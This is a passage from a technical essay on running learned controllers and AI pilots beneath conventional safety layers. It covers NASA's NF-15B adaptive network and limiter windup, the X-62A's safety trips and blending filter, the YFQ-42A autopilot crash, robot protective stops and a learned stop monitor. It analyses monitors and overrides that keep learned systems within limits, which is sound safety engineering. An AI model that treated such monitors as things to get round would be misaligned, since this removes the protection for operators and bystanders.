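Limiting a learning controller's output can make it learn the wrong correction. Suppose a damaged aircraft needs a correction of 12 units, but a limiter lets only 10 through. The missing 2 units leave an error that never goes away. If that error raises the network's output by 1 unit a second, then 20 seconds after reaching the limit, the network outputs 30 units while the aircraft still gets 10.

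Now the aircraft slows down and needs only 4 units of correction. It still gets 10, two and a half times what it needs, until the network's request falls from 30 to 10. The error is now 6 units in the other direction, so the request falls three times as fast as it rose, but this still takes almost 7 seconds. Ordinary controllers that accumulate error have the same problem, which engineers call windup.

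The floating limiter guards against this by sending a signal to stop learning. ASTM's architecture has no message of this kind. The short timers also help, because the limiter would disconnect the network before much could build up.

The published flight data do not show windup caused by the floating limiter. The claim that windup would have happened without the stop signal is an inference from the learning rule. In the formation flights, one pitch weight reached its cap, and Bosworth and Williams-Hayes suggest that this might have limited pitch tracking. However, the pitch weights in their example settled at fairly constant values, which does not look like windup.

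One test of the destabilised aircraft came closer to this kind of failure. The pilot moved the stick back and forth faster and faster until the aircraft could not keep up. The learning rule treated the lag as an error and changed the weights substantially. When the pilot repeated the test, the weights kept changing and one reached its cap. The aircraft then followed the reference model more closely, but the stronger corrections reduced its margin against fast oscillations. The network was adapting to an error it could not fully remove, although the limit came from the aircraft's own response and not from the safety software. Pilots do not normally fly like this, but Bosworth warns that gusts or abrupt evasive manoeuvres could have a similar effect.

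### What the flights proved

The programme showed that a neural network could learn in flight on a piloted fighter while conventional software contained its mistakes. The network could restore lost stability and, after the redesign, improve handling when a control surface was frozen. The first network came with a mathematical proof that its errors and weights would stay bounded, but a bounded oscillation can still make an aircraft very hard to fly.

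The flights did not prove that the network could handle unanticipated damage, because NASA chose the failures in advance and kept them small enough for a sudden disconnection to be safe. Bomben and colleagues concede that the design needed a lot of tuning, which "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure". The limiter also needed tuning. Although the network received no information about what had failed, Larson and colleagues set the speed of the limiter's window separately for each type and size of simulated failure. After real damage, the limiter would have no basis for selecting a setting.

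The NF-15B's networks had 23 weights, far fewer than the 769 parameters of the network that balanced Nesti and colleagues' pendulum. Engineers knew what each weight did, so they could set one to zero and see what changed. Nobody can trace a fault in a large trained policy that way. Most such policies learn before deployment and then keep their weights fixed, so the weights cannot wind up in operation. However, a policy that keeps training or carries a memory from one step to the next could have a related problem. AI agents have since flown whole manoeuvres and chosen the aircraft's path, whereas NASA's networks only adjusted how closely the aircraft followed the pilot's stick.

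## The X-62A and YFQ-42A: AI pilots above conventional flight software

In the US Air Force's X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, a learned agent takes over the pilot's stick, and conventional software turns its commands into movements of the control surfaces. The Air Force is developing uncrewed fighters with a similar division of labour. One of the prototypes, the YFQ-42A, crashed in April 2026 because of a mistake in the conventional software.

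### Mission software and flight software

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) distinguishes the aircraft's flight software from its mission software. The flight software, which includes the autopilot, handles the basics of flying. The mission software, or "AI pilot", directs the flight software and turns a human operator's basic instructions into specific manoeuvres. General Atomics builds the aircraft and its autopilot, while Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are developing the mission software. The Aviationist (2026) links the use of outside mission software to the Air Force's aim of avoiding "vendor locks", which would make it hard to change suppliers.

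The division also has a physical basis. Search (2025) explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that the F-16's airframe is deliberately unstable, so it does not return to steady flight on its own after a disturbance. The flight control system corrects it continuously and treats the pilot's stick movements as requests. Search, a test pilot, adds that an agent moving the control surfaces directly would be unlikely to succeed.

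| | X-62A | YFQ-42A |
|---|---|---|
| Commands going down | stick, rudder and throttle from the dogfighting agents; load factor and roll rate from a later safety filter | mission commands, not itemised in public |
| Status coming up | the aircraft's state, such as attitude, position, altitude and load factor; in the dogfights, also data about the opponent | data from the aircraft's systems, not itemised in public |
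| Switching on | a button in the cockpit, after the front-seat crew member loads an agent from a tablet | a ground console, from which an operator then sends instructions |
| Switching off | automatic limits or the safety pilot | not described |

Load factor, which the pilot feels as g, is the wings' lift divided by the aircraft's weight. When a planner commands 4 g, the flight software calculates how far to move the tail surfaces, based on the aircraft's speed, weight and balance. The published descriptions of both aircraft mention no message in which the flight software reports the weight and balance figures it uses, or how reliable they are.

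### Learned agents in a real fighter

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019. Its AI agents learned to dogfight in "billions" of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, and the developers added one before the live flights. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* says the company combined several AI techniques and used reinforcement learning "where appropriate", so its agents may also contain hand-written parts. Even so, the live flights are among the clearest public cases of a learned policy commanding conventional flight software.

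The X-62A has an unusual extra layer, a simulation system that can make the jet handle like a different aircraft. The agents send their commands to a simulated aircraft, and the real jet reproduces its motion. Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using* (2023) explains that the testers simulate an F-16 even when the F-16 is the aircraft under test, because this removes the quirks of one particular jet. An agent therefore flies an aircraft that behaves much like the model it was trained on. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reported no major issues in the first flights, in December 2022, but "some differences" from the simulations.

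| Period | What flew | Flights |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | agents from ACE and a second Air Force programme, against simulated opponents | 12, or about 14 |
| December 2022 to September 2023 | ACE agents, ending in dogfights against a crewed F-16 | 21 |
| September 2024 | a safety filter with a human pilot | 5 |
| April 2026 | an agent intercepting a target using a live infrared sensor | 8 |

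The sources disagree about some of these counts. For December 2022, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reports 12 flight tests, while the programme managers' figures in Breaking Defense add up to about 14. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), an Air Force account, gives 21 as the total for the whole ACE campaign, but Air & Space Forces Magazine puts all 21 before the dogfights.

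Over those 21 flights the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily, too often for anyone to verify each new version from scratch. According to an official quoted by AFRL, the team could fly a revised agent within hours because the aircraft's safety limits stayed in place whichever agent was loaded. Hobbs and colleagues had claimed this advantage for runtime assurance in general.

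Search notes that the dogfighting agents received the other aircraft's data directly instead of working from sensors, so the flights tested the agents' manoeuvring but not their perception. The tests in April 2026 began to cover perception. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes agents that used live infrared data to steer the jet towards an airborne target, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* counts 27 such intercepts. A parallel campaign tested stronger rules to keep an agent within limits set by its users.

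### Limits around the agents

The agents flew inside several sets of limits, and exceeding one did not always have the same result.

- **Training rules** cover safe conduct in mock combat. Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that wrote the software connecting the agents to the aircraft, built these rules into it and monitored them. Shield AI gives two of the criteria for calling off an engagement: descending below 10,000 feet, or coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft.
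- **Safety trips** are automatic. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that the system monitors more than 200 limits and dates from the late 1990s. When the jet approaches one of them, the system disconnects the agent, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to the safety pilot.
- **The safety pilot**, a specially trained F-16 instructor in the back seat, can disconnect the agent at any time. The jet then returns to its ordinary F-16 flight controls.

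This is a Simplex arrangement with a person as part of the backup. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad" at first and then slowly improve. The limits therefore need enough margin for the situation to worsen before the aircraft recovers, and the first monitor on the NF-15B lacked that margin.

The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* (2024) describes the safety trips as part of the agents. If so, an error in an agent might disable the limits on that agent. The Air Current's account is more convincing, because the trips are decades older than the agents and Gray says the team did not change them. Breaking Defense also quotes the school's director of research, who says the simulation and AI systems are "completely independent" of the F-16's flight controls.

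The published safety record is good but incomplete. According to Kohler, the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. The ACE programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots had not needed to take control in the earlier flights either. The War Zone quotes an official saying the campaign had "no violations of the training rules". None of these statements covers automatic trips, which can disconnect an agent before the pilot reaches for the switch. The public accounts do not include how often that happened.

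In the nose-to-nose engagements, the X-62A and the other F-16 came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph, presumably their combined speed. On a collision course at that speed, they would have met in about 1.1 seconds from 2,000 feet, or less than 0.6 seconds from the 1,000-foot limit. A safety pilot could hardly recognise and correct a mistake in that time, so safety in those passes depended mainly on the agent, the automatic limits and the pilot of the other F-16.

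The safety trips could keep the aircraft within its limits, but they could not make the agent a good opponent, and some problems were visible only to people. In early flights, Shield AI's agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, though Shield AI does not report that it broke any limit. The test pilots suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance, and the engineers built it into the training.

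### A gentler limit on the same aircraft

In September 2024, researchers tested a safety filter on the X-62A that takes control away gradually, whereas a safety trip takes it away completely. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the flights, in which a human pilot took the place of an AI agent and deliberately tried to break the limits. The filter repeats three steps.

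1. It predicts what would happen if the jet began a backup manoeuvre now, in this case a level 180-degree turn.
2. It finds the smallest safety margin, h, along that predicted path.
3. It blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−βh).

The constant β sets how sharply the filter takes over. Far from every limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. At the boundary, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. When λ is 0.5 near the altitude floor, a 0.5 g command from the pilot and a 1.5 g command from the backup combine into a 1 g command to the jet.

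The filter kept the jet above its altitude floor, below its ceiling and out of forbidden airspace in all 14 test scenarios. The team limited the command to between 0.2 and 4 g, but the measured load factor overshot those limits by fractions of a g because the filter used a simplified model of the aircraft's response. Singletary and colleagues count every test as a success, which is fair for overshoots this small. They could have reduced the overshoots by adding a margin or using a better model.

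The filter also began to act fairly far above the altitude floor, and the jet bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing towards the floor. Giving the backup more authority would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less control. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had already placed a related filter over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

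### An override that waits

Auto GCAS, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, takes the opposite approach and intervenes only at the last moment. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain and starts a recovery when it predicts a crash. The pilot can override it, according to Defence Blog.

A simple calculation shows how narrow the space for such an override is. Suppose a jet is diving at 30 degrees and 250 m/s (about 560 mph), with its wings already level. It can pull 5 g, of which about 4 g is left to curve its path after gravity takes its share. The radius of the curve is

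v² / a = 250² / (4 × 9.8) ≈ 1,590 m,

and the height it loses before levelling out is

1,590 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 213 m.

An override that starts below 213 m is too late, and one that starts above about 400 m risks annoying a pilot who was about to pull up anyway. The upper height comes from the designers' 1.5-second limit on nuisance interventions, which adds 188 m to the lower height at the jet's descent rate of 125 m/s. If the jet must first spend a second rolling upright, both heights rise by roughly 125 m.

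The lower boundary also depends on the aircraft's weight. If the jet is 20 percent heavier than the software assumes, the same lift produces only about 4.2 g, and the pull-out takes about 270 m instead of 213 m. If the software times the recovery for the lighter weight and leaves a margin of less than 57 m, the jet will hit the ground.

AFRL credits Auto GCAS with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots between 2014, when the Air Force fielded it on F-16s, and about 2020. The total may be higher now. These saves are strong evidence that an override can act late and still save lives, although the count excludes crashes that the system failed to prevent.

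The X-62A's trips can be set more cautiously, because a needless trip only interrupts a test and a trained pilot is ready to take over. The 1.5-second figure, which was based on human pilots' discomfort, may also be a poor fit for a learned agent, because an agent pulls up early only if it has been trained to.

### The YFQ-42A crash

The YFQ-42A is one of the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, semi-autonomous drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. It first flew in August 2025. In February 2026 it flew with Collins Aerospace's mission software. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026) reports that the software carried out a ground operator's commands for more than four hours.

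On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff from a company-owned airport in the California desert, destroying the aircraft but injuring nobody. General Atomics paused its test flights and reviewed the crash with the Air Force. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". The company changed the software, and according to Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap*, flights resumed on 20 May. Stassis (2026) reports in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* that the YFQ-42A, since renamed Vengeance, has also fired a missile from its internal weapons bay at a digital target.

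General Atomics' president, David Alexander, gave more detail in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026). The company's standard autopilot has flown nearly 700,000 sorties, but on drones that do not manoeuvre hard. The YFQ-42A uses a new fighter autopilot that has flown only about 43 times. It limits the commands it accepts and scales them with speed, which Alexander called "really complicated".

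Trimble describes the autopilot as a non-linear inversion design. Like the NF-15B's controller, it runs a model of the aircraft backwards, so errors in the model go straight into the commands. If the weight in the model is 10 percent too low, the autopilot's first estimate of the lift needed for level flight will also be 10 percent too low, and the aircraft will begin to accelerate downward at about 1 m/s². Sensor feedback would normally correct this, but an aircraft that has just taken off has little height or time for the correction. An error in the centre of gravity is often more serious, because it changes how strongly the aircraft pitches in response to its controls. General Atomics has not published the size or direction of either error, or explained how the miscalculation led to the crash.

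The conventional autopilot was itself still experimental while mission software was being developed to run on top of it. Even 43 flights without a failure would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate was below about 7 percent per flight. The Air Force official in charge of the programme told Defense One that the service prefers to take such risks in testing rather than in operations, which is reasonable for an uncrewed aircraft.

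### Was the AI flying?

It is not publicly known whether the mission software was active during the crash. The Aviationist wrote the next day that the public did not know whether the aircraft had been under human or autonomous control, and later statements from General Atomics and the Air Force do not make this clear. In the February test, the software was inactive until someone switched it on from the ground. Because the crash came so soon after take-off, the software may not have been switched on yet, but this is a guess.

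The review blamed the crash on the autopilot, which is separate from the mission software and which no published account describes as learned. The crash is therefore not evidence that the AI failed, although OECD's *AI-Enabled Combat Drone Crashes During Test in California* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, treats it as a malfunction of the AI system. The crash does not show that the AI was safe either, since the AI may not have been running.

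The crash supports a narrower conclusion, that conventional flight software can use a wrong model of its own aircraft and a planner above it may be unable to detect the error. If the mission software had been in control and had requested a normal climb, the autopilot would have converted that sensible request into the wrong control movements. Reports of height and attitude might have shown that the aircraft was not climbing properly, but not why. The planner could only have sent more requests through the same autopilot. On the X-62A, a safety pilot could at least have gone back to a separate set of flight controls. General Atomics has not said whether the YFQ-42A has an independent backup.

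Flight software could detect some errors of this kind before the aircraft leaves the ground. At a given thrust, an aircraft that is 10 percent heavier than its software assumes will accelerate about 9 percent more slowly along the runway. The software could compare the measured acceleration with the expected value and report a mismatch, giving the mission software or the ground operator a reason to abandon the take-off. A misplaced centre of gravity is harder to detect this way because it barely affects straight-line acceleration.

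## Industrial robots: learned motion and protective stops

Factory safety relies on the fact that a robot arm bolted to the floor can usually stop when its software goes wrong, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying. When someone comes too close, a sensor triggers a protective stop, an automatic halt that overrides whatever the arm is doing. This works well for arms that replay fixed motions, because the program can pause and then resume, but a learned policy's plan may no longer fit the scene after a stop. The usual way of stopping is also dangerous in itself on a humanoid robot.

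### The shared cell

In a cell that a person shares with a learned arm, commands reach the arm by two routes.

> cameras → learned policy → conventional controller → arm
> person sensor → safety-rated stop → arm, with priority when it acts

The policy turns camera images into small movements, such as 2 mm left and 5 mm down, and the conventional controller moves the joints to carry them out. The person sensor and the stop work independently of both. They are "safety-rated", meaning that engineers have used an accepted method to show how rarely they fail dangerously.

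*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a common layout that does not depend on how the robot chooses its motions. A laser scanner monitors a protective field around the robot and a larger warning field around that. The robot moves at full speed while both fields are empty. When a person enters the warning field, the robot slows in proportion to their remaining distance from the protective field, so it runs at half speed when they are halfway through. It stops when they reach the protective field.

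The main rules are in the International Organization for Standardization's ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the finished cell with its tools, workpieces and program. The 2025 edition of Part 2 (ISO, 2025) incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for people and robots working side by side. Part 2 has separate clauses for emergency stops, protective stops, normal stops and the restart interlock. Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in 2011, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*.

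The 2025 edition of Part 2 avoids the term "collaborative robot" because engineers can verify only a whole application as collaborative. For example, the same arm is more dangerous when carrying a hot metal bolt than when carrying a box of tissues. Machine learning does not appear in the clause headings of Part 2, so a learned policy presumably falls under the same rules as any other program that moves the arm.

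### How far away the person must be

The arm must begin to stop while the person is still some distance away. ISO/TS 15066 contained a formula for that distance, and the 2025 edition moved it into a binding annex, as *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) explains. The formula appears in full in a factory study by the Korean robot maker Neuromeka. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, list three separate margins at the end. With those added together as M, the formula is

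S = v_p(T + B) + v_r T + d + M,

where v_p and v_r are the speeds at which the person and the robot approach each other, T is the reaction time, B is the time the robot takes to stop, and d is the distance it covers while stopping.

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards the person at 1.0 m/s. The system takes 0.1 s to react, and the robot then needs 0.3 s and 0.15 m to stop.

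| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| v_p(T + B) | how far the person walks while the system reacts and the robot stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| v_r T | how far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| d | the robot's stopping distance | 0.15 m |
| M | margins for a hand that reaches past the sensor's boundary before detection, and for errors in the measured positions of the robot and the person | 0.20 m |
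| S | required separation | 1.09 m |

The person's walking accounts for more than half of the total distance, so the result depends heavily on reaction time and the assumed walking speed. Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 m. The walking speed of 1.6 m/s comes from another standard, ISO 13855, which sets 2 m/s for a reaching hand. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes only 0.8 m/s because the workspace is small. That speed would cut the distance in the example above to 0.77 m, which is enough only if nobody walks faster.

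Slowing the robot also reduces the required separation, which is the purpose of the warning field. At 0.5 m/s, with the same brakes, the robot stops in 0.15 s and about 0.04 m, and the required separation falls to about 0.69 m.

The distance the formula gives also depends on what the robot is holding. If a heavy part makes the arm 20 percent harder to slow down, the arm takes 0.36 s and 0.18 m to stop, and the person must be about 13 cm further away. ISO 10218 has a clause on setting the payload. A fixed program picks up the same part every time, but a learned policy may pick up something its designers did not plan for. The stop would then rely on the wrong weight, as the YFQ-42A's autopilot did.

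### Restarting in the middle of a plan

Most learned policies for robot arms predict a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, and carry out several of them before observing the scene again. This delays the policy's reaction to anything that happens in between, as noted in *CALVIN-MAX* (2026), a benchmark that changes the scene while a robot is working. Kim and colleagues' policy for inserting cables runs five actions per chunk at 20 actions a second, so it acts for a quarter of a second on one set of images. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.4 m in that time.

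The safety-rated stop acts independently of the policy, so the chunk does not add to the stopping distance, but finishing the chunk after the stop can cause problems. Suppose the policy has queued five downward movements of 1 cm each to push a cable into a hole. The arm stops after two of them because a worker has reached in, and the worker nudges the motor sideways by a few millimetres. If the controller then carries out the remaining three movements, it will press the cable into the circuit board. In Kim and colleagues' task, the clearance between cable and hole is 0.3 to 0.6 mm.

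A controller whose clock keeps running during a protective stop may go through its queued actions while the arm stands still. The policy's next chunk of actions may then start from a position the arm never reached. If the queue holds absolute positions, the arm could also lunge toward the latest one when it restarts.

The obvious remedy is to empty the queue and take a new image. *RESETTLE* (2026), a recovery method for robot policies, discards the pending actions when it intervenes, carries out one recovery action and gives the policy a fresh view of the scene. *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) handles the loss of a camera similarly, by dropping the rest of the chunk and querying the policy at once. Neither method was designed for protective stops, but both show that developers can build the reset into the interface. For that to work,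 the policy software has to receive a signal when a stop occurs.

Emptying the queue does not erase any earlier images the policy has stored. *CALVIN-MAX* notes that some policies store such images, and that the arm may already be moving when the scene changes. A policy that stores images could restart with a record of smooth motion followed by an image of a stationary arm.

Even a policy without a memory may restart from a position that never occurred in its training. People usually demonstrate a task without stopping, so the recordings contain few examples of an arm stopped with a cable half inserted. Developers could add demonstrations that start from such positions. Kim and colleagues recorded 180 demonstrations of cable insertion and then five more that began where the policy had failed. Those five covered unfamiliar motor positions and finished insertions that the software had not recognised,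 but the same method would work for restarts after a stop.

Designers also have to decide whether a robot restarts by itself or waits for a person's permission. Neuromeka's arms resume by themselves when the worker leaves. Other cells require a person to press a reset button, which prevents a machine from moving off by itself, as Cruise's car did in San Francisco, and gives the person a chance to notice that a part has shifted. Kim and colleagues object that push-buttons interrupt the work and reduce output. In their cell, a worker came by every 12 to 15 minutes to load and unload parts, so one press per visit would have reduced output only slightly. A busier cell might lose much more output.

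### Training an arm that can always stop

In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022), Thumm and Althoff of the Technical University of Munich built the protective stop into the way a robot arm carries out a learned policy's commands. In their simulation, a six-jointed arm on a workbench had to reach a target position while a person walked up to the bench and worked there. The policy learned by trial and error and chose a new intermediate position up to five times a second. A conventional checker ran 250 times a second, so it could make about 50 checks during a single action.

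1. The checker plans the next 4 milliseconds of the intended motion, followed by a full stop along the same path.
2. It works out all the space that the person could occupy before the arm comes to rest, assuming that no part of the body moves faster than 2 m/s.
3. If the arm's path and that space do not overlap, the arm carries out the 4 milliseconds. Otherwise it follows the last stop that passed the check.

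The arm starts at rest and begins a movement only with a verified way of stopping, so it is always stationary before it can touch anyone. A person can still walk into the arm, which Thumm and Althoff count as a safe collision.

One agent trained with the checker and another without it, on two tasks. In the first, the targets were random and the person sometimes blocked them. In the second, the person stood in the shortest path to the target, so the arm had to go around the person or wait.

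| | Without the checker | With the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Random targets: episodes with a dangerous collision | about 20% | none |
| Random targets: success rate at the end of training | about 65% | about 65% |
| Person in the way: episodes with a dangerous collision | almost all at first, later about 25% | none |
| Person in the way: outcome | did not learn to reach the target | learned to go round the person |

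The equal success rates for random targets show that the checker hardly hindered the agent in that task. About 10 percent of the protected agent's episodes ended because the person walked into the stationary arm. Another 25 percent or so ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the way to the target. In the second task, the checker helped the agent learn. A collision ended the episode, so the unprotected agent rarely got far enough to discover a way round, while the protected agent could stop and try something else.

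The person's movements came from a single motion-capture recording, shifted by up to 20 cm and one second, so the success rates may not hold for people who behave differently. The guarantee is broader and covers any movement up to 2 m/s, provided the system can measure the person's position within a known error and the arm follows its planned path exactly.

### Fewer interventions

The first checker looked only one small step ahead before the stop, so the policy could begin an action that the checker had to interrupt partway through. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) check the whole action before the arm begins it. If the action could lead to an intervention, the software replaces it with one that passes the check, chosen either at random or to be close to the original. The step-by-step checker remains in place.

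In a simulated reaching task near a person, the original checker intervened in up to 7.5 percent of the policy's steps at the start of training and 2.5 percent after it. Both new methods cut this to about 0.25 percent. An episode could last 400 steps, so interventions in a full-length episode would fall from about ten to one. An intervention may be a brief slowdown rather than a halt, because the arm resumes as soon as a new motion passes the check. Random replacement did not reduce the agent's reward, and the other method reduced it slightly. The paper reports rewards rather than success rates, so its results are hard to compare with the 65 percent in the earlier study.

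The team also tried the simplest alternative, penalising the agent for each intervention. In a separate navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 had no effect, but with a penalty of 0.1 the agent prioritised avoiding interventions over everything else and did the task much worse. A designer would have to find a suitable value between the two for every new task.

Thumm and colleagues then ran their policies on a real six-jointed arm. The agent with the original checker completed the task consistently, and the new methods gave smoother movements and fewer interventions. Their evidence is a video without published counts, so the tenfold reduction was measured only in simulation.

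### When cutting the power makes the robot fall

Thumm and Althoff's guarantee depends on a stopped arm being safe for as long as it stays stopped. A walking humanoid lacks that property, because it falls if it loses power. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) compare stopping a humanoid with a standard emergency stop from Siemens, their employer. The Siemens stop cuts the power with two monitored switches, and the whole chain has a calculated dangerous failure rate of about 7 per billion hours. A humanoid has to stop by standing still and balancing, which takes power, sensors and working software, and nobody has a comparable failure rate for that.

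A more abrupt stop can be less safe for a legged robot because it can knock the robot over. If the stop command arrives while the robot has one foot in the air, it must put that foot down before it halts.

Ding and colleagues built a 3 m by 1.5 m test cell for a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot that walked between two stations and moved a small cube. A light curtain guarded the open side. When something broke the beams, a safety-rated controller wirelessly sent the robot a stop command, which ordinary onboard software passed to the robot's own balancing controller. Ding and colleagues call that balancing controller a "policy" but do not say whether it was learned. After any stop, a person had to confirm the restart.

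The team cut the communication link in four different ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve stops without a fall are encouraging, but they show only that the fall rate for such stops is below about 22 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Ding and colleagues leave measuring the robot's stopping distance at different speeds to a later study.

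The estimated longest response time, about 1.1 seconds, looks too short. It matches the sum of the slowest listed delays only if the wireless message takes no more than its usual 39 milliseconds. The settings allow up to 192 milliseconds, which brings the total to about 1.27 seconds, and the longest measured stop took 1.3 seconds. A person moving at 1.6 m/s covers 1.76 m in 1.1 seconds and 2.08 m in 1.3 seconds. Both distances exceed the width of the test cell, and the robot may be walking towards the person at the same time.

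Ding and colleagues discuss a proposal to use a neural network that predicts whether the robot can still stop without falling and triggers the stop before that becomes impossible. The network follows the same logic as a Simplex monitor, but it is learned from data, so it does not provide the missing failure rate.

ISO is drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that could become unstable without power. Keeping people at a distance may also be a poor way to make these robots safe. In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, an expert named Wise points out that a humanoid is useful because it touches things, which is difficult if its safety depends on never touching anything.

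### A production line with a learned stop monitor

Neuromeka went further than most developers by using a neural network to determine when its arms should stop. Kim and colleagues installed two arms on a working production line for electric motors. One picked up motors and inserted three cables into each, and the other soldered them. A conventional program ran the steps in order, using fixed motions for the predictable parts and learned controllers for grasping, inserting and positioning the soldering iron. The arms worked without a fence and produced 108 motors in 5 hours 10 minutes.

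The neural monitor used data from a lidar sensor in the corner to estimate, ten times a second, which parts of the surrounding space contained an obstacle. If more than 0.1 percent of the inner zone was occupied, the arms stopped. If an obstacle was only in the outer zone, which reached 0.3 to 0.6 m beyond the table, the arms slowed to 70 percent of normal speed. Kim and colleagues call the monitor a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

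The researchers chose a learned monitor because a simple rule stopped the arms too often. They replayed lidar data recorded during the production of ten motors with workers nearby. A rule that stopped the arms for any lidar reading within 0.2 m of the table would have added 23 percent to the production time, compared with 9 percent for the neural monitor. This comparison measures the time lost to stops, not how often each monitor would miss a person.

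In principle, the network could have learned from its training data to treat the noise of a real sensor as a sign that the space is clear. It learned to recognise obstacles from simulated boxes of various sizes. The team then added less than eight minutes of real lidar recordings to stop it reporting obstacles that were not there. These were all made with nobody present, so every real example was labelled empty. During the run, the monitor repeatedly slowed and stopped the arms as workers approached, so the network had not learned this error in any obvious way, but a rare miss would be hard to spot in five hours.

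Besides the monitor, the arms had a built-in collision stop and moved gently enough to limit the harm from a blow. Kim and colleagues calculated that the harder-hitting arm carried at most 0.295 joules in the slow-down zone, which is below the 0.49 joules they allow for a hand but well above the 0.11 joules they allow for a face. They considered a face unlikely to be in reach because the arms worked between 0.9 and 1.2 m above the floor, but a worker bending over the table could still be hit in the face. They note that slowing the arms to 43 percent of normal speed would also meet the limit for the face. The calculation covers only blunt contact, not burns from the hot soldering iron that one of the arms held.

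Two of the 324 cable insertions failed, both because of how a learned controller and a conventional program interacted. The cable caught on the edge of the hole, bent and then snapped in, which made it vibrate. When it was briefly fully inserted, the learned controller signaled success and the conventional program immediately ended the step. The cable then settled only partway in. The team later made the program wait until the success signal had lasted for half a second. Unlike Uber's one-second hold on emergency braking, this delay puts nobody in danger.

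Those failures spoiled two solder joints and hurt nobody. Five hours on one line is far too short to estimate how often a learned policy would injure someone. Accident reports could eventually make an estimate possible, but only if they record the policy's output, the motion the controller carried out and when the stop was triggered. If a report recorded only that an arm struck a worker, readers could not tell whether the cause was a bad plan or a late stop.

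### Learned safety components in EU law

A monitor like Neuromeka's raises a legal question that the cable-insertion policy does not. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces a 2006 directive. It applies to machines placed on the market from 20 January 2027, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation* by BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety. Van der Zwaan (2026), of the software-testing company Solid Sands, gave the same date in March 2026.

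For most machinery, the Regulation does not require an outside body to check conformity. A European Parliament summary lists six higher-risk categories for which it does. One is safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A learned policy that only proposes motions, while a conventional scanner and stop protect people, would seem to fall outside this category because it is not the safety component. A neural network that triggers the stop is a safety component, so whether it falls in the category depends on what "self-evolving" means.

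On a narrow reading, the term covers only systems that keep learning in use, as the network in NASA's NF-15B did. Neuromeka's monitor was trained before the run, so it would not be covered. Intertek (2025), a testing company, takes the broader view that the term also covers models that have stopped learning, because their unpredictability comes from the training. On that view, most safety components based on machine learning would need an outside assessment. Intertek has a commercial interest in more testing, and its reading is not law. The term's wording favours the narrow reading, since a network with fixed weights no longer evolves, but its purpose favours Intertek's, because fixing the weights does not make a network's mistakes easier to predict.

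A manufacturer could avoid the question by using the neural network to slow the arm and a certified laser scanner to stop it. But the scanner would need a large protective field, which in a crowded cell would bring back many of the unnecessary stops that led Neuromeka to use a neural network.

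## Simulation and laboratory tests: policies trained with and without a safety filter

Thumm and Althoff's simulated arm learned its task with the safety checker on, and the checker stayed on afterwards. Other researchers have tested adding a safety filter only after training, or training with one and then removing it. Most of these tests use small drones, simulated robots and textbook control problems. They are a poor guide to accident rates, but they can isolate causes in a way that crash investigations cannot. They show that a policy trained with a filter can come to depend on it almost completely, and that penalizing the policy heavily enough for the filter's corrections during training can greatly reduce that dependence.

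### The filter as an optimisation

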